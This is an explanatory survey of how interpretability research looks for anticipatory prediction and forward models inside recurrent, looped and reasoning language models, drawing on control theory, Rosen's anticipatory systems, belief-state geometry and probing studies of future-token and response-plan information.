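# Anticipatory prediction and internal forward models in reasoning and recurrent AI systems

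## Background: how these systems work and how their insides are studied

Anticipatory prediction means estimating what is likely to happen and using that estimate to guide what to do now. People and animals do this all the time. A tennis player, for example, starts to run before the ball has crossed the net. Neuroscientists explain part of this ability by forward models, mechanisms that take a present state and a possible action and predict the state that would follow. Researchers in artificial intelligence ask whether trained neural networks contain anything similar. The question is most relevant to recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back into themselves, and reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Both do a lot of computation between receiving a problem and responding, so they could be looking ahead, but finding out whether they do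 requires experiments on their internals.

A neural network is a large set of small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights and passes on a single number. A training algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs do well on some measure, so the network's makers do not design its inner workings themselves.

### Tokens and next-token training

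A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a German title by Einstein whose 12 words become 27 tokens. The book also describes an imagined model that, given the phrase "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase and runs the network again on the longer phrase. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next rises to 0.77. The program generates text strictly from left to right, and each token it adds stays in the text and constrains what follows.

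In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict each next token in billions or trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, to make the correct token more probable next time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

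During pretraining, the text continues with the real next word whatever the network guessed, so the network always reads words written by others. In use, it also reads its own output, which makes up a growing share of the text. Its weights no longer change at that point, so only the text so far and the numbers the network computes from it vary while it runs.

### Layers, hidden states and attention

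Those computed numbers are the hidden state, which is what a network holds internally at a given moment, as distinct from its input and output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, commonly between 12 and 96 of them. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it, so information from early layers can survive to the last one. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the list for the current position into probabilities for the next token.

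Layers also move information between positions, and attention is the mechanism for that. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reduce it to a weighted sum:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, over all positions j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers at position j, and αᵢⱼ is its weight in the calculation for position i. To compute the weights, the network scores how well the list at each position j matches the one at position i, then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. In a full transformer, trained weights first convert each list into separate versions for making the comparison, for being compared and for being passed along, and many such comparisons run in parallel. Most important here, the condition j ≤ i means that the calculation for position i can use only the lists at that position and earlier ones.

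Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired" and to the road if it continues "was too wide". When the network processes "it", it has no access to the words that follow, though its hidden state may contain some information about both candidates. Any information about later text in a transformer of this kind must be computed from the text so far.

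### Recurrent networks and looped models

A recurrent network handles the past differently. It takes in one item at a time, and at each step it computes a new hidden state from the new item and the previous hidden state. In the simplest version, which Jurafsky and Martin trace to a 1990 design by Jeffrey Elman, the update is

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ₋₁ the hidden state one step earlier, U and W are tables of weights that stay the same at every step, and g is a fixed non-linear function. The output depends on hₜ.

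In practice, transformers and recurrent networks differ in how much earlier information they can access. At the 5,000th token of a document, a transformer with a long enough context can still draw on the hidden states at all 4,999 earlier positions. A recurrent network has only its present state, perhaps a few hundred numbers. That state can in principle include something from the very first word, but any detail the network did not keep is lost. Any preparation a recurrent network makes for later must therefore be in that one state, where a researcher can look for it, whereas a transformer can often delay the work and retrieve what it needs from earlier positions.

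Training can lead a recurrent network to store information for later use. The hidden state at one step affects the output at that step and, through the next hidden state, the outputs that follow. The training algorithm works backwards through the sequence and adjusts the network's weights based on how each state contributed to both current and later errors. Something similar happens in a transformer, where later positions draw on earlier ones through attention. Training on the next token can therefore reinforce a computation that is useful only several tokens later, though it does not guarantee that a particular network will learn one.

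Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, are transformers that apply the same layers several times before each output, whereas an ordinary transformer has separate weights for each layer. Their recurrence runs through the model's depth rather than along the text. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic form as h₀ = P(x), then hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ) for R rounds, then a prediction G(h_R). P prepares the input, F is the shared block of layers and G turns the last state into probabilities. Attention to earlier positions works as in an ordinary transformer.

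Designs differ in which layers they repeat and in what order. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two orders. A model with three layers and two rounds can run the whole stack twice (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) or run each layer twice before moving on (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). The paper's Loopie models, the larger of which has 20 billion parameters, use the second order. Two earlier models, Ouro and Huginn, mainly use the first. Ouro has up to 2.6 billion parameters and runs four rounds. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats a block of four layers, so 32 rounds make 128 layer applications.

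Huginn and Ouro also differ in training. Huginn's designers penalised errors only after the final round, so the intermediate states could take any form. Ouro's designers applied the next-token objective at every round, which trained the intermediate states to predict the next token as well. Interpreting a forecast read from an intermediate state therefore requires knowing which of the two designs it came from.

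### Chain of thought and reinforcement learning

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the input for what the model writes next. This gives a transformer more rounds of computation on a hard problem and lets it store partial results in the text, outside its hidden state. Researchers first obtained these chains by putting worked examples in the prompt. Developers now train reasoning models to produce them by default.

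Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the network acts, a scoring rule rewards the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For reasoning, developers favour problems with answers that a program can check. In one standard problem, the model has to work out how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 each. It gets the reward if its text ends in 48. Unlike in pretraining, there is no target for each word the model writes before the answer.

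Reinforcement learning is older than language models and is also used to train agents that play games or control machines. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) study a recurrent network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban this way. The network is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of how the puzzle responds to moves. Bush, Chung and colleagues contrast it with MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that has such a model by design and uses it to search through possible moves before choosing one.

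### Two senses of prediction

"Prediction" can mean the objective developers trained a network on, or something the network does while it runs. Much confusion about language models comes from mixing up these two meanings. Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the difference by analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. Alexander argues that next-token training similarly shapes a network's internals, but they don't have to consist of guesses about tokens.

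The argument shows that training on the next token doesn't imply that a system can only compute local word statistics, but it also doesn't show that such a system must have a rich picture of what lies ahead. Alexander thinks that the inside of such a network "probably looks like a world-model", but that is a further claim about particular networks and needs its own evidence. At many positions, a network can predict the next token without representing anything beyond it. For example, it can put "of" after "a cup" without having determined whether the cup holds tea.

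Training on reward alone does not require an agent to state predictions or penalise it for wrong ones, but it may still favour internal prediction. In Sokoban, for example, a box pushed into a corner cannot come out again, so a single careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. An agent that registered where its moves were leading would collect more reward than one that did not. Training may also favour a large stock of good habits that need no prediction. The label "model-free" means only that the designers did not build in a model, and the network may still have learned one.

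### Probes and interventions

Answering such questions requires methods from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of networks. An invented example can illustrate its two basic tests. Suppose a small recurrent network operates the barrier at a railway crossing. Every second it receives signals from sensors along the line and outputs "up" or "down". Its hidden state is a list of 200 numbers. A researcher wants to know whether those numbers encode that a train is coming.

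The researcher first trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen quantity from hidden states. She records the hidden state at 10,000 moments and labels each one by whether a train reached the crossing within the next thirty seconds. The probe multiplies each of the 200 numbers in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "train" if the total passes a threshold. She finds weights that give the right answer on these recordings, then tests whether they also work on new ones. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers because probes leave the network unchanged.

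Even if the probe is right 95 percent of the time, it may be computing the answer itself, since the raw sensor signals also contain hints of a train. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training a second probe on the raw input alone. If that probe were right only 70 percent of the time in the railway case, the difference would be good evidence that the network's processing had made the information easier to read. A variant called the logit lens needs no fitting. The researcher applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict at that point, as lecture slides from Wellesley College explain.

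A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the hidden state, which is weak evidence that the network uses it. To test whether the network does, the researcher needs to change part of the hidden state and observe the effect on the barrier. There are three common ways to make this intervention.

- Ablation removes something. With a real train approaching, she sets the part of the state that carries "train" to zero. If the barrier now stays up, the network needed that part.
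- Steering adds something. With the line empty, she pushes the 200 numbers in the direction that the probe associates with a train. If the barrier comes down while every sensor is silent, the change in the state caused it.
- Patching transplants something. She copies part of the hidden state from a run with a train into a run without one, and checks whether the barrier behaves as it did in the first run.

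Interventions can also mislead, because a large change may put a network into a state it never enters in ordinary operation, where its behaviour is little guide to how it normally works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such off-distribution interventions among the main limitations of the field. Patching reduces this risk because the transplanted values come from a real run, although the mixture of two runs can still be unnatural. A useful control is to make a change of the same size in a random direction. If this has the same effect, the researcher has learned only that the network is easily disrupted.

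### Sparse features and feature circuits

Researchers studying a language model often don't know what to look for, as the researcher in the railway example did. The individual numbers in the hidden state are little help, because one number may respond to several unrelated concepts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is called superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction in the hidden state, spread over many numbers. Directions that are nearly at right angles interfere only slightly.

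Researchers try to recover these directions by training a second network on the model's hidden states. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a transcoder, which learns to approximate the output of one part of a layer from that part's input, h. It converts h into a much longer list of numbers, z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and computes the approximation from z. Training pushes most entries of z to zero for any given text. The few that remain active are called sparse features, and each should represent a single concept. A person labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more or less likely, so the label can be wrong. Hanna and Ameisen test their labels by setting a feature to zero or multiplying it by five while the model runs, with randomly chosen features as a control.

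A feature circuit is a causal diagram that links the input tokens, through the active features, to the scores for possible next tokens. The number on an arrow between two features shows how much the first directly raises or lowers the second. In an example adapted from Sawant and Krejčí, when a model reads a sentence about Michael Jordan, a feature for the name and a feature for sport might both feed a later feature for basketball, which raises the score of the token "basketball". A researcher can follow the arrows backwards from an output to see which internal concepts contributed to it and by what route.

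This goes a step further than the railway tests. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers moved from asking whether a network encodes a property, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to what algorithm connects the input to the behaviour. Circuits are an incomplete attempt to answer the third question. In Hanna and Ameisen's method, the numbers on the arrows are exact only when the model's attention pattern is held fixed, so the diagram shows what passed between positions but not why attention linked them.

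## What counts as anticipation, and what a forward model is

The barrier at the railway crossing could work in four ways, each matching a word that people often use loosely. In the simplest, the barrier comes down whenever a train runs over a sensor up the line. This is reaction, because the barrier responds to something that has already happened, without any representation of a later state in between. If a computer also uses the sensor timings to calculate that the train will arrive in 40 seconds, and shows that figure on an office screen, the system makes a prediction, but the barrier still responds only to the sensor.

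A system anticipates only when its prediction affects what it does. If the barrier closes when a train is estimated to be 30 seconds away, it will wait longer after a slow goods train trips the sensor than after an express does. Planning goes further and compares possible actions by their predicted results. A planning system might predict what would happen if it closed the barrier now or let the queue of cars clear first, and then choose.

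### Rosen's definition

The best-known definition of an anticipatory system comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. In *Anticipatory Systems* (Rosen, 2012; first published in 1985), he proposes that an organism can contain a predictive model and act on its output. The model and its predictions exist in the present, so they can influence behaviour without violating causality. Science rules out anticipation in the literal sense, where the future helps determine how a system changes now, because effects cannot come before their causes.

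The formal version has two parts. The system contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and the model lets it change state now to suit what it predicts for later. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, expresses this as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

S(t+1) = F(S(t), Ŝ(t+1))

where S(t) is the present state, Ŝ(t+1) is the system's own prediction of its next state, and F is the rule that produces the next state from the two. In a purely reactive system, the second term is missing.

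Chrisley makes two points that matter for experiments on networks. First, the equation has to describe causes, so the prediction must help cause the next state, and it's not enough that an observer could describe the system this way. Second, every anticipation involves two times, the time when the system has it and the time it is about. A person can anticipate on 23 December what Christmas Day will be like, and may anticipate it differently on 24 December. A researcher who finds a forecast in a hidden state therefore has to say both when the network holds it and what moment it concerns.

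Rosen's definition doesn't require a good model. Judith Rosen, his daughter, argues in her preface to the second edition that errors reveal such models. In western New York, native plants start going dormant in mid to late August, prompted by cues such as the shortening days. Perennials from places without such winters keep flowering until the first freeze kills them. She concludes that each plant has a model of its native environment, which fails when someone moves the plant elsewhere.

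This reading is too broad. A plant that shuts down when the days fall below a certain length would make the same errors without needing to represent winter. If such fixed responses count as models, then almost every well-trained network is anticipatory, because training favours responses that suit what usually comes next. A more useful test is whether the system contains a representation of the coming state, and whether changing that representation would change the behaviour.

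Other readings of Rosen are stricter. In *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, Soto-Astorga and Letelier list several conditions, including that the model must run faster than the thing it models and must help preserve some property of the system, such as its organisation. They class current AI systems, including large language models, as reactive in Rosen's sense. Researchers can test whether a network's internal state runs ahead of events. But the preservation condition could exclude a machine however well it predicted, so it bears more on what makes organisms special than on whether a network looks ahead.

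### Thermostats and lookup tables

An ordinary thermostat reacts to the current temperature, turning the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Suppose the radiators stay hot for ten minutes after the boiler stops, and the installer lowers the upper setting to 20 so that the room doesn't get too warm. The thermostat now switches off earlier, but only because the installer accounted for the extra heat. A thermostat that measured how fast the room was warming, calculated the temperature ten minutes ahead and used that figure to decide when to switch off would be anticipating, though in a very small way.

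A lookup table is a harder case. A device that plays noughts and crosses from a table with a perfect move for every position never loses, and some of its moves set up a win two turns later. Whoever wrote the table looked ahead to choose those moves, but the device only finds the current position and reads off the move, and no entry describes a later position.

Now suppose the table lists, for each position and each legal move, the position that would result. These entries are predictions because they describe what would follow a move, even though they are stored in a table. A program that consults them before it moves is anticipating, and if it compares several moves by their results, it is planning.

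An observer who saw only ordinary games could not tell the two devices apart, but changing the goal would reveal the difference. If completing a line meant losing, the table of results would still be correct and the program would need only a new rule for choosing among the results, whereas the table of moves would have to be rewritten.

### Forward and inverse models

The table of results is a simple forward model. The term comes from control theory and the study of movement, and Corbacho (2018), in *Towards the Self-constructive Brain*, credits it to work by Jordan and Rumelhart in 1992. In a 1996 paper, Miall and Wolpert proposed that the brain contains a forward model of the body, which takes the present state of the motor system and a motor command and predicts the state that follows:

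predicted next state = f(present state, action)

For an arm, the state might be the position and speed of each joint, and the action is the command to the muscles. A forward model differs from an ordinary forecast because it takes the action as an input. A network that always acts the same way in a given state can learn to predict the next state from the current state alone. Its predictions may always be right, but it cannot work out what would happen if it acted differently.

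In AI, the more common term is "world model", which is used broadly. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to two components: states of the environment that the agent cannot observe directly, and a transition model that predicts how those states change, both through the agent's actions and on their own. The transition model serves as a forward model. An agent can use it to plan by inferring a sequence of actions that would lead from the present state to a desired one.

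An inverse model answers the opposite question. It takes the present state and a wanted state and gives the action that would lead from one to the other:

action = g(present state, wanted state)

A forward model gives one answer for each action, but an inverse model may have several right answers, because several actions may lead to the same result. For example, an arm with two 30-centimetre segments, moving on a flat table, can put its hand 30 centimetres forward and 30 to the left in two ways. It can point its upper segment straight ahead and bend the elbow 90 degrees to the left, or point the upper segment to the left and bend the elbow 90 degrees to the right. A network that learned from examples of both might settle on the average, which is a straight arm at 45 degrees. The hand would then be 60 centimetres from the shoulder, when the target is only 42 centimetres away.

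A forward model can help with this kind of learning. The learner can see how far the hand was from the target, but not which muscle commands were wrong. Corbacho describes how a learner can pass the outcome error backwards through the forward model to work out how the commands should have changed. Once it has learned the right commands, it may no longer need the forward model to make the movement. An inverse model receives a desired state, which is a goal and not a prediction, so skilled movement towards a goal doesn't show that the system predicts anything.

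### Acting on late information

Forward models are especially useful when feedback is slow. Suppose that signals from the hand reach the brain 100 milliseconds late. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time, so the signals place it 10 centimetres behind its actual position. A controller that stopped the hand only when the signals showed it at the target would stop it 10 centimetres past the target. The controller would then pull the hand back, again using late signals, and could end up swinging it back and forth around the target.

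A forward model can supply the missing 10 centimetres. It starts from the last sensed state and works forward in small steps to the present, applying the commands the brain has sent in the meantime. If there were no new commands, the hand has kept its speed and is at 30 centimetres. If instead the brain sent a command to brake 50 milliseconds ago, and the hand at once began to slow by 10 metres per second every second, it covered 5 centimetres before the command and 3.75 after it. It is now at 28.75 centimetres and moving at half its earlier speed. Extending the old movement would give the wrong position and twice the actual speed. The model therefore needs a copy of the outgoing command, which neuroscientists call an efference copy.

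The late signals are still useful for checking the prediction. *On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) quotes Miall and Wolpert's description of the Smith predictor, a 1957 control design that does this. It uses each prediction immediately but also stores a copy until the feedback arrives, then compares the copy with the feedback. In the example, it would store the estimate of 28.75 centimetres for 100 milliseconds, until the signals describing the same moment arrived. If they showed the hand at 27 centimetres, something must have slowed it more than the model predicted.

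Dasgupta, Goldschmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Recurrent Neural Forward Models with Synaptic Adaptation for Complex Behaviors*, built a similar check into a simulated six-legged robot. Each leg has a recurrent network of 30 units that receives a copy of the command to one of the leg's joints and learns to predict the signal from the foot's contact sensor. The control system compares this prediction with the actual signal and adds up the differences over time. If the foot should be on the ground but isn't, the leg reaches further for a foothold. If the error builds up while the leg swings forward, the leg lifts higher to clear an obstacle. With this method, the simulated robot crossed large gaps, walked on rough ground and climbed over obstacles.

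The robot's designers deliberately built in the copied command, the prediction and the comparison. Nobody builds these into an ordinary language model or a model-free game-playing agent, so researchers have to look for each one separately.

### Anticipation without an internal model

Some researchers argue that a system can anticipate events without an internal model. Daniel Dubois distinguishes weak anticipation, in which a system uses a model to predict the future, from strong anticipation, which arises from the system's own dynamics without a model. Stepp and Turvey develop the idea of strong anticipation for living things. They describe anticipation as keeping in step with another process while running ahead of it, and argue that an organism can do this through the way it is coupled to its environment.

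They illustrate the difference with a baseball fielder trying to catch a high ball. The fielder could estimate the ball's initial speed and direction, calculate where and when it will land, and run there. He could instead watch the ball and move so that its image keeps rising at a steady speed.

To see the geometry behind this second method, suppose a ball leaves the bat at 20 metres per second upwards and 20 forwards. Ignoring air resistance and rounding gravity to 10 metres per second squared, it lands after 4 seconds, 80 metres away. The height of its image for the fielder is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from him. The table gives this ratio for three fielders who stand still.

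| Fielder's distance from the bat | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | How the image rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 metres (too close) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 | Faster and faster |
| 80 metres (landing point) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | At a steady speed |
| 90 metres (too far) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 | More and more slowly |

A fielder who moves back when the image speeds up and forward when it slows down will therefore arrive where the ball lands. For balls hit to one side, the fielder can use a related method: running so that the image travels in a straight line.

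Neither method requires the fielder to represent the landing point. If anticipation means letting a representation of a future state affect present action, this fielder is continuously reacting rather than anticipating. Stepp and Turvey call it strong anticipation, because the fielder and the ball together form a system whose normal course ends in a catch. The dispute is partly about a word, but the two accounts of the fielder also lead to different predictions. If the floodlights failed while the ball was in the air, a fielder who had calculated the landing point could keep running towards it, while one who depended on the image would have nothing to guide him. Both methods are hypotheses about what real fielders do, but they show that a fielder could arrive in the right place at the right time without forecasting where the ball will land.

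Stepp and Turvey's other main example is harder to classify, because in this case the future really can be read from the system's present state. It consists of two linked systems, x and y:

dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = f(y) + k(x(t) − y(t−τ))

The first system runs by itself. The second follows the same rule f, but also receives a correction of strength k, which depends on the difference between x now and y a time τ ago. The correction pushes y until its past value matches the present value of x. Once y(t−τ) equals x(t) at every moment, y(t) equals x(t+τ), so y predicts x a time τ ahead, although the equations use only present and past values.

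This works even when x is chaotic, so that tiny differences in its state grow quickly and make it hard to forecast. Stepp and Turvey show this in simulations and reproduce measurements from a pair of linked lasers, in which the receiving laser runs ahead of the one that drives it. The delay is in a different place in the lasers. The driving laser responds to its own output only after a delay, while the receiver gets that output almost immediately and so responds first. The match breaks down if the delay is too long, and when x suddenly changes course, y continues the wrong way for a while.

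One objection is that y does contain a model of x, because the same rule f governs both. Stepp and Turvey reply that the rules need not match, and they show a simple two-variable oscillator running ahead of a chaotic three-variable system. But in their simulations, y matches x more reliably when the two systems have the same parameters. When they cut the link, y keeps x's rhythm for a time that depends on how similar the two are. Something that resembles its target and can continue without it for a while is close to what most people mean by a model. The difference between weak and strong anticipation may therefore be one of degree.

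A recurrent network reading a stream of input has the same general form as y, because its state depends on an incoming signal and its own past. A probe trained on y could predict the future of x almost perfectly, but this would not show that y uses the information.

### Five claims about looking ahead

The claim that a trained network looks ahead can mean at least five different things, and each needs its own evidence. A network can't use information it doesn't have, but the claims are otherwise largely independent. For example, the walking robot checks its predictions against its foot sensors but never compares alternative steps.

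1. The hidden state contains information about the future. A probe can show this, provided that it clearly beats one trained on the raw input.

2. The network uses the information. This requires an intervention: when a researcher alters the forecast in the hidden state and leaves the input alone, the behaviour should change to suit the new forecast.

3. The information shapes earlier steps. A driver who intends to turn left at the next junction might simply remember this until the junction comes, or might also move into the left lane beforehand. Researchers on language models call the first case forward planning, where an internal representation of a later output causes that output. They call the second backward planning, where the representation also shapes the outputs that come before it. To show backward planning, a researcher has to replace the representation of the later output and find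 that the earlier outputs change to fit the replacement.

4. The network can predict the results of actions it does not take. The researcher needs its predictions for several actions from the same starting state, including some it would normally avoid, and must then check them by making each action happen. If the predictions are right only for the action it usually takes, it may have learned what normally comes next and nothing about the alternatives.

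5. The network compares its predictions with what arrives. To test this, the researcher presents the same input twice, once when the network has reason to expect it and once when it doesn't. The hidden state should contain a signal that grows with the mismatch, and changing that signal should alter what the network does next. Responding to new input is not enough, because an ordinary thermostat does that without having predicted anything.

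## Information about the future in a network's hidden state

The weakest of the five claims is that a hidden state contains information about the future. This is almost inevitable for a recurrent network that predicts well. Suppose every string in the training data is either "a - a" or "b - b", and the two are equally common. The token after the first letter is always "-", so the letter doesn't affect that prediction, but it determines the next one. When the network reads the dash, its only record of the past is its hidden state. If that state was the same after "a" as after "b", it will still be the same after the dash, and the network will get the last letter wrong half the time. To predict well, the network has to keep the first letter in its state even while the letter doesn't help predict the next token.

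A transformer can solve the same problem without doing this, because attention can retrieve the letter from the first position later. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pair of strings, with C in place of the dash, to prove that a next-token predictor can be perfect even if its final state after the first letter is identical for both strings. In a transformer, the lower layers at that position still contain the letter, since it is the input there, but the final layer can discard it.

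*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes this freedom. A small extra network has to predict the transformer's next final-layer state from its current one and the next token. In the example, the state after the dash must differ between the two strings, because the last letter depends on it. The extra network can predict that difference only if the state after the first letter differs too. This training therefore requires the transformer to carry the letter forward as a recurrent network does, while ordinary next-token training does not.

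### Belief states

If a source produces text by moving between internal conditions that an observer can't see, the observer's belief state is the probability that the source is in each condition, given the tokens so far. The condition governs what the source does next, so the belief state is what a good predictor needs from the past: it determines the probability of every continuation, however long.

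Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each of the three conditions a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. It could have come from the condition that always prints 1 (probability 1/3) or from the random one (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). Rescaling these so that they add up to one gives 2/3 and 1/3. The source is therefore about to print a random digit with probability 2/3 and a 0 with probability 1/3. The general rule is

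η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

where η is the list of probabilities, x is the new token, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability that the source, starting in each condition, prints x and moves to each other condition.

Three of the belief states that this rule produces are especially useful here:

| Tokens seen so far | About to print 0 | About to print 1 | About to print a random digit | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
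|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three cases lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it. If a network's hidden states differ between these cases, they contain information about the future beyond what is needed to predict the next token.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of such sources and used linear regression to read the belief states from the hidden states. For one source with three conditions, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the regression recovered that fractal from the 64 numbers in the final layer. The regression still worked when fitted on 20 percent of the data and tested on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of belief states and texts, it put every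 point in the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from any data.

A second source prints two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's hidden states closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). But the regression recovered the belief states only when it used all the layers together. The final layer had lost some of the distinctions between belief states, which is consistent with the proof by Hu and colleagues.

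A belief state is still a summary of the past. In these experiments, the networks kept the parts of the past that matter later, in a form that a linear map can extract.

A complete belief state also contains more than a separate forecast for each future token. Hu and colleagues give the example of four equally likely strings, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After either D or S, each of the next two tokens is equally likely to be A or B. But the two tokens match after D and differ after S, and a probe that predicts each token separately would miss this.

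### Reading later text from language models

When a language model generates text, what comes later depends on the model as well as the prompt. If it always picks the most probable token, the prompt and the weights determine the whole answer before the first word. The answer is therefore predictable in principle, and the experiments measure how much of it a simple method can read from the hidden state.

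*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to recover tokens beyond the next one from the hidden state at a single position in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. For instance, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the paper tested whether the state at "in" already contained "York". One method was a linear map from the state to the later token. Another was to copy the state into a run on unrelated text and let the model continue from there. The best version of this second method used ten artificial prompt tokens, trained to bring out what the state contained.

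The trained prompt recovered the token after next more than 48 percent of the time. A bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, was right 20.1 percent of the time. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas for the immediate next token it peaked in the last layer. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26 percent when confidence was below 30 percent to 95 percent when it was above 90 percent. Accuracy on names such as New York was only 44 percent, so names don't account for the result.

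The 48 percent figure is easy to overinterpret because Pal and colleagues tested only places where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. In the transplant runs, the model could also use the original next token, such as "New", along with the transplanted state to predict the token after it. The linear maps had only the state. They did better than the bigram model but scored about 25 percentage points lower than the trained prompt.

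Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead, at properties of whole answers. They used eight open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, made up of four base models and their instruction-trained versions. They recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the answer began, and trained small non-linear probes to predict properties such as the answer's length, the number of steps in a maths solution, which of four animals a story would feature, and which of five options the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They also predicted whether the model would get a hard question right, which they call confidence.

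The probes beat random guessing on every classification task. For length and number of steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the actual values in the instruction-trained models and more weakly in the base models. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, though less accurately, and within each model family the probes did better on larger models. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were far worse than the probes' predictions.

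Dong and colleagues chose properties that the first word of the answer doesn't reveal, for example by making the model explain its reasoning before choosing an option. They did this to avoid a shortcut: if a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe can tell "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting French.

But a probe could also predict length from the type of question, even if nothing in the network represents length. A question about why oceans matter, for example, calls for a longer answer than one about the capital of France. Likewise, the probe for confidence might be detecting how hard the question is. Dong and colleagues point out that accuracy generally increases over the layers, which they take as evidence of learned computation, but one would expect the same increase if attention were just gathering the words of the prompt at the last position.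 A probe trained on the prompt's text alone, like the raw-input probe that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban, would help to distinguish these explanations.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for story animals and for confidence at later points in the answer. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an outline, then works more locally, and finally returns to the overall plan. But the dip may have a simpler cause. They had trained the probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, and those in the middle of an answer may have a different format. They leave causal tests to future work.

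### Why the horizon depends on the task

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid some of the problems with probes by measuring mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities A and B, it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

and it is zero if they are independent. Hidden states have too many numbers for this to be practical, so the researchers trained a separate network to compress them into a small set of codes and counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. They then compared the code for the model's processing of the prompt with the code for its final-layer state at each later token.

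They trained small language models from scratch on two tasks. In the first, the model continued strings from an artificial grammar. The mutual information was highest for the first new token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In the second, the prompt was a shuffled list of the connections in a network of numbered points, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. The mutual information stayed high along the path. On short paths, with two intermediate points, it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first.

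The difference makes sense because a grammar allows many continuations, so a token ten places ahead depends on tokens the model hasn't generated yet. In path-finding, the prompt contains the whole map and the goal. Suppose the model must find a path from 1 to 2, where 1 connects to 11 and 23, 11 connects to 8, and 8 connects to 2, but 23 doesn't lead to 2. The model can't reliably choose 11 as the first step unless it has traced the route to 2. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that there is less uncertainty about the point next to the goal, and that the model may work backwards from there, as a person might.

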